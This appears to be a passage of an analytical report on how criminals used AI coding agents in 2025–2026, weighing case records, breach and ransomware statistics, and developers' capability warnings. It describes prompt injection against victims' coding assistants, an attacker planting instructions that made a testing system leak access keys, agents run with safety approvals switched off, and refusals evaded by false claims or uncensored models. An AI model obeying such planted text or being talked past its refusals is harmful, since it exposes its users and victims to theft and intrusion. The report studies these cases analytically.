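In October 2026, SOCRadar reported on another open server, which belonged to a Russian-speaking criminal it calls CyberXero. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes him as an initial access broker, someone who breaks into networks and sells the access to other criminals. The server held session logs, attack tools and stolen data.

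CyberXero ran two campaigns. One attacked websites around the world that used WordPress, a common publishing system, or sold goods online. In one automated run, his software scanned 4,708 targets and gained access to the administration pages of 429, about 9%. It then took 61 seconds to plant 32 web shells, which let an attacker control a server remotely. The other campaign targeted Ukrainian energy companies and other critical infrastructure, including a heating supplier in Kharkiv. SOCRadar confirmed thefts totalling more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations.

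Claude Code ran 51 specialised agents for scanning, combining exploits and working inside networks after a break-in. The operation also used PentAGI, an open-source AI system, with Cobalt Strike, a commercial hacking tool that criminals often misuse. The operation may be less advanced than these tools suggest, because the WordPress campaign relied on known flaws and ordinary scripts can also plant 32 web shells in a minute. SOCRadar describes the attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, where the potential harm was greatest, as manual.

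AI probably saved CyberXero a good deal of time coordinating his tools and studying targets, but it is less clear which of his break-ins depended on it. CloudSEK's *AI Agent Driven Offensive Operation Crypto Wallet Credential Compromise* describes a case with the same uncertainty. The operator ran Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents through the messaging app Telegram, with all their safety approvals switched off, and had records of more than 12,000 hidden administrator accounts on WordPress sites. But the agents fed an automated exploitation system, and such systems could attack thousands of websites before agents existed.

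### Signs of more than known flaws

Most of the attacks so far have relied on known flaws, weak security settings or stolen passwords. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes two cases in which attackers used Claude to find flaws that nobody had documented.

One group of Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates, had agents search security products and network devices for flaws around the clock. The agents took the software apart, wrote exploits for suspected flaws and tested them on copies in a lab. The work on network devices produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its own lab. It stole student records from an education company and citizens' details from a government agency in Southeast Asia, but Anthropic doesn't tie either theft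 to the new flaws. One of the students already had professional experience from an internship at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job.

In the other case, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in how WordPress reinstalls itself, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including the details of party members and donors. The campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's paying customers, so its traffic blended in with theirs.

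In the same report, Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Some of the flaws were new, but finding a flaw in WordPress and using it to create an administrator account is a familiar kind of attack. Defenders still have no patch to install when the flaw is new. These two cases are therefore the best sign that released models can help attackers with work that used to need specialists, although the evidence comes only from Anthropic's own records. All the hacking operations in its report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos or Fable ones.

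Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage group that used agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild it when they did. The group had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Skilled spies have always adapted their malware, but each new version used to take them time. If agents can do this with little human work, defenders gain less from learning to recognise a particular program.

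### Where the agents let attackers down

Anthropic concludes from its cases that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Cisco Talos is more cautious. It concludes from the logs it collected that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they could do with AI, and that beginners got tools that worked but had limited functions and were hard to improve.

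In one of Talos's examples, a person with little understanding of programming wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website with traffic. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions. The model built him a basic tool after he claimed it was for testing, but repeatedly refused to help further once his purpose became clear. The refusals made the tool harder to run, and he had to keep arguing with the model to get anything fixed.

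Another operator, who may have been doing some legitimate security work, asked an agent to find real passwords for a WordPress site. The agent wrote a program, fixed the program's memory problems and tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. A more experienced attacker might have given up much sooner. Agents make it easy to keep trying, but that doesn't help much if the approach is bad, and the extra attempts give defenders more to notice.

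Attackers can also get around refusals by switching to an uncensored model, which developers of closed models can't prevent. One Spanish-speaking attacker did this after spending a long time trying to persuade another model to attack small apps that run inside Telegram. The uncensored model attacked them readily and, in at least one case, copied an app's database, with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records.

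Some ambitious attacks failed. A Russian-speaking criminal described in Anthropic's report tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. Along the way, though, he stole keys from an AI company and used them to continue his attacks at the company's expense.

Talos and Anthropic may both be right, because they are describing different attacks. Agents have helped some low-skilled people carry out real break-ins. The man in the OALABS case got into companies through known flaws, but his attacks were much less sophisticated than those of the Russian spies or the Chinese students. The most sophisticated operations in these records still mostly involve people who were already skilled.

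### Attacks on the victims' own agents

Some attackers have targeted the coding agents that their victims use, a risk that tests of an agent's hacking ability don't measure. TeamPCP, a criminal group tracked by Google, hides malicious code in software packages that many programmers download. The Hacker News reports that since April 2026 the group has used DUSTMAKER, a program that steals credentials and tampers with the workspaces of victims' AI coding assistants. Text planted there can hijack an assistant the next time its owner uses it. TeamPCP's previous program stole credentials without touching the assistants, so the newer one gives the group another way to attack a programmer's machine. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model used a related method. He planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system that made it reveal its access keys, then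 tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days. Other criminals have distributed fake copies of Claude Code that steal users' passwords.

### How much did the agents add?

The table compares each attack with what the same attacker could probably have done using older hacking tools and no AI. "Small" means the attacker could have done about the same thing on about the same scale. "Moderate" means the attacker could have done something similar, but with more time, more people or fewer victims. "Large" means the attacker probably could not have done it. These grades are judgements, and are least certain where the attacker's skill is unknown or the evidence comes only from the developer.

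| Case | Main evidence | Attacker's skill | Harm confirmed or reported | What the agent probably added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's records | High | A handful of break-ins; impact unknown | Moderate: more targets at once |
| Mexican agencies | Recovered files and commands | Unknown | Gambit reports nine breaches; two agencies dismiss them | Moderate to large: one person may have done a team's work |
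| OALABS case | More than 1,000 recovered sessions | Low | At least 14 companies breached; no known profit | Large: most of the technical work |
| Bissa | Files on an open server | Competent | More than 900 companies breached | Small: repairs and improvements to a scanner |
| Ransomware operator | Gambit's investigation | Probably experienced | One database stolen and a firewall outage, among six intrusions | Small to moderate: faster searching, with costly mistakes |
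| CyberXero | Session logs and files on an open server | Competent | 628,000 records from four organisations | Small to moderate: coordination and research |
| Chinese-speaking students and colleagues | Anthropic's records | Trained, early in their careers | Student and citizen records stolen | Moderate: a much faster search for new flaws |
| French-speaking activist | Anthropic's records | Uncertain | At least 14 organisations breached | Moderate to large: a new exploit and many targets for one person |

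## How common is this misuse, and has total harm risen?

Recovered logs and developers' case reports show what some attackers have done with coding agents, but not how many others are doing the same. AI developers are best placed to count these attackers. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of accounts it had banned during a one-year period.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. About 80% of the attackers had used Claude Code. The most common activity was developing malware (560 accounts). Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between machines inside a network.

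Each account also received a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts.

| Part of the score | Maximum | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | A model able to help with the requested harm; access through Claude Code or the programming interface |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by investigators and Anthropic's automated classifiers |

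The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If each half had about the same number of accounts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 percentage points. The rise is therefore too large for chance to explain, but it may reflect a change in Anthropic's detection or in how the score works rather than in the attackers.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the average score. If Anthropic got better at spotting people who were inside a victim's network, it would have banned more of them, which would have raised the average even if such people were no more common than before.

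The 832 accounts are also a selected group, because the study left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match to ATT&CK. An agent leaves a record of each command it runs, so people who used Claude Code were probably more likely to be in the sample. The 80% figure therefore may not hold for everyone who misuses Claude. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their published results are shares of a fixed sample, which can't show whether that number is growing.

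Claude graded each attacker's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues checked how much this mattered by removing the skill grade from the score. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. But the rise from 33% to 56% could still depend on the skill grade, because Claude could have graded everyone a little higher in the second half of the year.

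The extra points for Claude Code could also have raised scores, because an attacker who moved from the chat window to the agent would score higher for the same activity. However, people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only agentic tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. Either the extra points are few, or people who used agents scored lower on something else. Anthropic could settle this by recalculating the trend without those points.

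Verizon's annual report on breaches included a slightly shorter version of the data, covering 793 accounts. Fewer than 1% of these were rated high or critical risk, according to Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). The rise is therefore almost entirely a move from low risk to medium, and a small change in scores can move many accounts across that threshold. For example, if the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), the average would have to rise by only about 6 points to increase the share above the threshold from 33% to 56%.

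Changes in what people asked for are better evidence because they don't depend on the score. Requests to look up accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop tools fell by 12% and requests for phishing by 8.6%. Better detection could also explain some of this shift, but the shift fits the real attacks in which agents worked inside victims' networks.

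Verizon also checked how new the attackers' techniques were. Munera reports that the typical technique already appeared in 55 known pieces of malware, and that fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. This suggests that attackers mostly used Claude for familiar work, as they did in most of the recorded cases. But ATT&CK's categories are broad, so an exploit for an undocumented flaw in a web server can share a category with one copied from a website.

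The study shows that hundreds of people misused Claude Code for hacking, and makes it fairly likely that more of them were using it during live break-ins by early 2026. We can't tell from it how common this misuse is, because we don't know how many attackers Anthropic missed, how many used other companies' models, or how many of the 832 would have attacked the same victims anyway.

### Counting published reports

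Another way to look for a trend is to count publicly reported attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public online ledger, listed 289 as of 17 November 2026. Its introduction doesn't identify who runs it, so readers have to judge it by the reports it collects.

| Year | Incidents | Incidents in which AI did some of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
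| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At that pace, 2026 would end with about 200 incidents, two and a half times as many as in 2025. But the ledger covers much more than coding agents. All five incidents from 2023 involved faked voices or faces, such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping. The last column is closer to this report's subject, and it has grown much faster than the total. In 25 of these 92 cases, the ledger's editors judged that the AI ran the attack on its own.

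The ledger grades each incident by how strong the evidence is that the attacker used AI, not by whether AI made the attack worse. In the 146 "confirmed" incidents, the model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. In another 110, graded "strong", a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected", and some of those rest on the attacker's own claim.

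Most incidents also have little independent support. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and the other 31 are known only through an incident database. One publisher can be enough when it has the original logs, as OALABS did. But when the only publisher is the model's developer or a company that sells security products, nobody else may have checked its account.

The ledger carries a warning that it counts published reports, and that count can rise even if attacks do not. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks every year, and researchers write about 3% of them in one year and 8% in the next. The ledger's yearly count would rise from 30 to 80, although the number of attacks stayed the same. The share of attacks that gets reported has probably risen somewhat, because developers now publish regular reports on misuse and researchers know to look for an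 agent's logs on a hacked server. A single developer can also add several incidents at once. For example, all five of the ledger's incidents for February 2024 concern groups that used ChatGPT.

Attackers may also use AI for attacks they would have carried out without it. If a gang makes 100 attacks a year and uses an agent in 20 of them one year and 60 the next, its AI-assisted attacks triple without any increase in victims. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* has the same limitation. It reports that one in four malicious breaches in 2026 were "AI-enabled", 56% more than the year before, which would put the earlier share at about 16%. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. AI may have made them worse, but attackers who use it may also choose larger companies, which can afford investigators who discover that AI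 was involved.

Automated trackers add to the confusion. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry for Anthropic's study of 832 accounts, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), has an AI-written summary that describes "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks", which the study didn't measure. Another entry, OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026), covers an annual report by the security company CrowdStrike. Both entries are for publications, so it would be a mistake to count them as attacks.

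Journalists can make similar mistakes. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, whether or not AI was involved. In its headline, Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) misreported this as AI helping hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches.

### Data breaches

To find out whether total harm has risen, we need figures that include attacks made without AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is one of the broadest sources, combining cases from incident-response firms, police forces, insurers and others. The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%, making this the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years.

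This is consistent with agents writing exploits for criminals, but the data cover November 2024 to October 2025, a period that ended before most of the cases described above and long before GPT-5.5, which could finish AISI's simulated network. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), Verizon's analysts blame slow patching instead. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, which gives attackers more time to use an old exploit, with or without AI. Munera adds that the typical organisation had 50% more of these critical flaws to fix.

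SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the number of confirmed breaches in Verizon's data also nearly doubled, from 12,195 to more than 22,000. This total depends on which organisations send Verizon their cases and how many they send, so the increase doesn't mean that breaches nearly doubled worldwide. For the same reason, changes in the shares are more informative than changes in the total.

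Sources differ even on the share of attacks that begin with an exploited flaw. Sophos (2026), a security company, surveyed 2,158 security and IT leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous 12 months. Exploited flaws caused 18% of the attacks, down 14 percentage points from the year before. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), which describes cases where the company helped extortion victims, also reports that exploitation of flaws declined between April and June 2026. Phishing and other tricks had become the most common way in.

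Sophos and Coveware looked at different kinds of victims than Verizon did, so their results don't contradict its report. Coveware's figures matter more here because they come from a period when much stronger agents were on sale. If agents had made exploits the easiest way into most companies, Coveware's cases should have shown it, at least among extortion victims. Attackers may have used agents to write better phishing messages instead, but the figures don't separate those from messages that people wrote.

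### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs publicly name victims on websites called leak sites, usually to pressure those who haven't paid. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) count these victims. Cryptocurrency payments to the gangs appear in public transaction records, which the analysis company Chainalysis uses to trace them. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis's totals for 2025.

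| Measure | Period | Figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments (Chainalysis) | 2025 | About $820 million | Almost none since 2024 |
| Attacks claimed by gangs (Chainalysis) | 2025 | — | Up 50% since 2024 |
| Victims on leak sites (Check Point Research) | April to June 2026 | 2,139 | Up 33% in a year |
| Victims on leak sites (Flashpoint) | January to June 2026 | 6,256 | Up 45% in a year |
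| Average payment (Coveware) | April to June 2026 | $1.88 million | Up 176% in a quarter |
| Median payment (Coveware) | April to June 2026 | $150,000 | Down 50% in a quarter |

The number of victims has clearly risen since early 2025, although estimates of the increase differ. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint counted almost 50% more victims than Check Point. Each company monitors its own set of leak sites and decides for itself which claims are credible.

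The measured increase also depends on the comparison period. Check Point's count of ransomware victims for April to June 2026 was 33% higher than a year earlier. For January to March, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) put the yearly increase at only 5.3%, after excluding the gang Cl0p, which had attacked about 390 victims in one campaign in early 2025. The number of victims hardly changed between those two quarters of 2026, so the large difference between the yearly increases comes from the 2025 figures.

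The timing also gives little reason to think the newest agents caused the increase. Victim numbers were already high in 2025 and stayed flat in spring 2026, when stronger models came out. Earlier agents could have contributed to the 2025 rise, and so could falling payment rates, because gangs name more victims when fewer pay. But if the share of victims who pay fell from 28% to 23%, the number on leak sites would rise by only about 7% without any more attacks, which is too little to explain an increase of a third.

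The number of active ransomware gangs did rise as agents improved. *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports an increase from 71 to 93 in a single quarter. One of the fastest-growing gangs was The Gentlemen, which has a core team of about nine people. Its leaked chats show that the administrator used AI coding assistants to build the gang's software for managing attacks in about three days, though he still needed enough technical knowledge to correct the code. AI may therefore be helping new gangs form by making their software faster to build, even if it doesn't improve the break-ins. But police also broke up several large gangs in 2025, and Chainalysis found that this scattered their members across many smaller ones.

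Coveware's average payment jumped because a gang called Silent Ransom collected a few very large payments from law firms. Its members phoned employees pretending to be IT staff, and in some recent attacks they walked into the office and persuaded people to let them use a computer.

Ransom payments are a poor measure of total harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year. One attack of this size can add more to a year's total harm than thousands of small ones.

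### How quickly attackers use new flaws

The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack should be a more sensitive sign than the number of breaches. Attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw and write an exploit, and agents have become much better at this kind of work.

Most of the available evidence is about extreme cases. Lagonsin reports that the gap between a flaw's publication and its exploitation is now sometimes a matter of hours. This is consistent with agents writing exploits faster, but skilled groups could already move that fast when a flaw was valuable enough. A comparable average for 2026 would be more useful, but we don't have one. An average that includes zero-days can also mislead, because more zero-days would shorten it even if nobody had become faster at writing exploits for published flaws.

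The figures on zero-days are also too old to test the newest agents. According to Munera, attackers used 29% of the flaws on the US government's list for 2025 before public disclosure. We would need the same figure for 2026 to see whether the share rose as agents improved, and even that would include only zero-days that somebody noticed. A rise could come from agents finding more flaws, governments and criminals buying more of them, or defenders monitoring better.

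CrowdStrike measures speed at a later stage of an attack: how long intruders take to get from the first machine to another. The average in 2025 was 29 minutes, less than the year before. The OECD's entry connects this to AI, but an attacker who buys a working administrator password can also move very quickly.

### Why the totals could miss a real effect

Many of these figures are published late. Verizon's report appeared seven months after the end of the period it covers, so the same series won't show much about the agents of 2026 until 2027. Payment totals also change after publication. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024, then raised the total by almost 10%, to $892 million, as it identified more payments.

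A small effect would also be hard to distinguish from normal variation. If agents added 10% to the number of ransomware victims, Check Point's quarterly count would rise by about 200, but Cl0p's campaign in early 2025 alone added about twice that many. Some kinds of harm barely appear in the figures, because a spy has no reason to name a victim on a leak site and a company that pays a ransom quietly may never be listed on one.

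Ransom payments can stay flat while attacks increase, if victims get better at defence. Ransomware gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 but collected about the same amount of money. Chainalysis attributes this partly to companies recovering better after an attack, and to pressure from regulators not to pay. If agents helped cause the extra attacks, the payment total would not show their effect. Total harm may still have risen, because victims who didn't pay would still have lost working time and private data.

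Attackers may also have become better at breaking in without being able to profit from it. The average price of access to a hacked company fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Darkweb IQ figures quoted in The Record. The firm describes an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. Criminals who sell such access still earned about $14 million in 2025, the same as in previous years. If buyers paid close to the average price, they must have bought far more access, but the gangs' income from ransoms didn't grow.

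AI may have helped create this glut, as Chainalysis suggests, but so have programs that steal passwords in bulk. Gangs seem to have access to more systems than they can use, so an agent that only provides more access may add little harm. The attacker in the OALABS case also gained access he couldn't use. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes how he reached a machine connected to a bitcoin wallet worth roughly $4 million but couldn't take the coins because the file with the keys was encrypted.

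This limit may not last, because agents could take on more of the work of searching stolen files, picking out the most damaging ones and negotiating with victims. The suspected ransomware operator who asked Claude which databases mattered most was already using an agent for part of this work.

The totals do give a rough upper limit for the effect so far. If agents had doubled the number of successful extortion attacks by mid-2026, victim counts should have risen by much more than 33% or 45%, unless something else was also reducing them. The figures are consistent with an effect of 5 or 10%, or with no effect.

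## What have the warnings about future models said, and how have they fared?

The effect on crime so far is unclear, but developers and governments have repeatedly warned about stronger models, some of which have since gone on sale. We can check the warnings that were specific enough against what has happened.

A warning is easiest to check if it specifies what the model will be able to do, who will use it to attack, how they will get it (as a public product, through a restricted programme or as a download), what harm should result, and by when. Suppose somebody warns that by the end of 2027, untrained criminals using open-weight models will double the number of small firms hit by extortion. We could check that in 2028. A warning that AI will transform the threat landscape specifies none of these details, so no event could refute it.

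### The thresholds behind the warnings

Developers' warnings mostly refer to thresholds in their own safety policies. The table gives shortened versions of the definitions that the Frontier Model Forum collected from its members. A "hardened" system has strong, up-to-date defences.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person gets enough help to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
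| Anthropic | The model significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Meta | The model breaks into a well-protected corporate network by itself, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or enables widespread fraud |
| Microsoft (highest of four levels) | A low-skilled person can find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or an expert team can use new strategies against hardened targets |
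| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model, unaided, develops "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do. The Forum explains that a threshold based on risk, meaning how likely and severe the harm would be, would measure the danger more directly, but that companies can't yet estimate either reliably. When a developer announces that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has therefore answered the first of the five questions but may not have answered the others.

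The thresholds also focus on people with little skill. The Forum notes that the thresholds generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may gain less from the tools but could do the greatest harm. Skilled people ran most of the sophisticated operations in the recorded attacks, so a threshold based on how much the tools help novices could miss much of the danger.

### From High to Critical

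In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of its High level of cybersecurity capability, but expected later models to reach it "in the near future". In December, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) set out a plan to treat every new model as though it could reach High. The share of OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles that its models solved had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

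OpenAI first applied the High safeguards to a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company did so because it couldn't rule out that the model was High, though it had no definitive evidence that it was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the model less carefully, calling it the company's first that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

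The evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own cyber range, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 tries, so a model with a 5% chance per try would be counted as solving a scenario more than half the time. In one of the three unsolved scenarios, security software could lock the attacker out, which made it the closest of the 15 to a hardened target. Irregular, the outside tester, also gave the model CyScenarioBench, a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them.

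OpenAI also described High differently in the two announcements, so whether the warning came true depends partly on which description we use. In December, High meant a model could produce working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The zero-day part resembles what OpenAI later called Critical. In February, High meant a model could remove bottlenecks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. A model that exploits ordinary flaws in bulk might meet that description, and attackers were already using agents for much of that work.

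OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway. Logged-in users could use its advanced hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring, but frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity. A month later, OpenAI extended the same approach to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

Anthropic was stricter in April, when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. That decision was also a warning, because it implied that general access would be too dangerous for now.

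In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) quotes their statement that AI is accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". On Uren's reading, the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. The agencies also see the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation shrinking.

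OpenAI's next warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came on 7 August. In it, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met the Critical threshold. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. On 1 September, it decided that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test in which leading American models had gained full control in about half the tasks that summer. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the computer when the browser opened a prepared file.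 In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full administrator rights.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it still falls short of the full definition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes a few systems and does not say how much the experts guided the model. Outsiders cannot confirm the classification from what OpenAI has published.

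Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of Astra and described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public version did not include everything OpenAI had tested. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it blocks exploit creation and allows only defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws.

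### How definite were the warnings?

The table scores each warning on the five questions, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly". AISI's warning is its July estimate of how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The last row covers *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues), a report on future AI systems that could run whole hacking campaigns as well as today's top criminal or state-linked groups.

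| Warning | Capability | Attacker | Access | Date | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025: new models could reach High | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | 1.5 |
| OpenAI, February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | 4 |
| Anthropic, April 2026: the decision to restrict Mythos Preview | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Five Eyes, June 2026, as Uren describes it | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | 1.5 |
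| AISI, July 2026: open-weight models are months behind | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | 2.5 |
| OpenAI, September 2026: Astra is Critical | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Ee and colleagues: autonomous hacking agents | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | 3.5 |

A high score means a warning is easy to check, but a vague warning can still be right. The Five Eyes agencies were addressing organisations that needed to improve their security and could do so without being given a date or a named attacker.

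The warnings are weakest on harm. Ee and colleagues name two extreme outcomes, a cyberattack that accidentally escalates towards nuclear war and an agent that nobody can shut down, but neither would show up gradually in statistics. The Five Eyes warn of a shrinking gap between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation, which is easier to observe. Reports of exploitation within hours are consistent with that warning, but they don't show that AI is the cause.

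The February warning is the most definite, partly because OpenAI said which harms it had in mind. OpenAI's High safeguards address sustained campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption with very large effects. The company separates such campaigns from "conventional cyber abuse", which includes phishing, stealing passwords and opportunistic ransomware. Most of the recorded attacks with coding agents look more like conventional abuse. They are real harm, but they don't confirm the warning, and ransomware totals can't refute it.

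A warning can also prevent the harm it describes. If OpenAI's filters stopped someone from using Astra against a power company, the public record would look the same as if nobody had tried. The lack of a disaster since September is therefore weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated, especially after so short a time.

The predictions about capability have done better. OpenAI expected a High model soon and treated one as High within three months. It then said that Astra might be Critical, and its later tests supported that. These successes would be weak evidence on their own, because OpenAI chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and announced the results. However, AISI's outside measurements of how fast the models are improving also support the predictions.

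### What a cyber time horizon measures

AISI estimates cyber time horizons from a large set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

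horizon = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI wrote in May that it couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, which measured models against the times of ten security professionals. The study found that offensive capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures horizons for general programming, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024.

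### One extrapolation at three speeds

The table starts from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and applies AISI's two rates, along with a faster, invented one.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time to reach 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 hours | 9.2 hours | 23 months |
| 3 months | 4.3 hours | 68 hours | 15 months |

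Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. At the slowest rate, models would become reliable at a full working day's hacking task around the end of 2028. At the middle rate, they would get there in late summer 2027, and at the fastest, at the end of 2026. The choice between AISI's two published estimates moves the date by 16 months. When AISI left out each model in turn, its second estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would move the date by only about four months.

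AISI's later work put the best models released by April 2026 at roughly 2 hours with the same token limit, up from 16 minutes seven months earlier. The 8-month doubling time would have given 29 minutes by then, and the 4.7-month doubling time 45 minutes. The increase to 2 hours means doubling about every 2.4 months.

That figure probably overstates the pace of progress, because AISI thinks Sonnet 4.5 was below the frontier for hacking when it came out. The recent horizons are also uncertain, because experts have attempted AISI's six longest tasks only a few times, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

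The token limit matters more than the doubling rate. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the best models had already passed the eight-hour mark by mid-2026.

Reliability also matters. GPT-5.5 sometimes finishes The Last Ones, which takes an expert 20 hours, far longer than any model's 80% horizon. That horizon is too strict a measure for an attacker who can try many victims, but it may be too generous for a spy who has one well-guarded target and may get only one try.

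### How soon the public gets a "future" model

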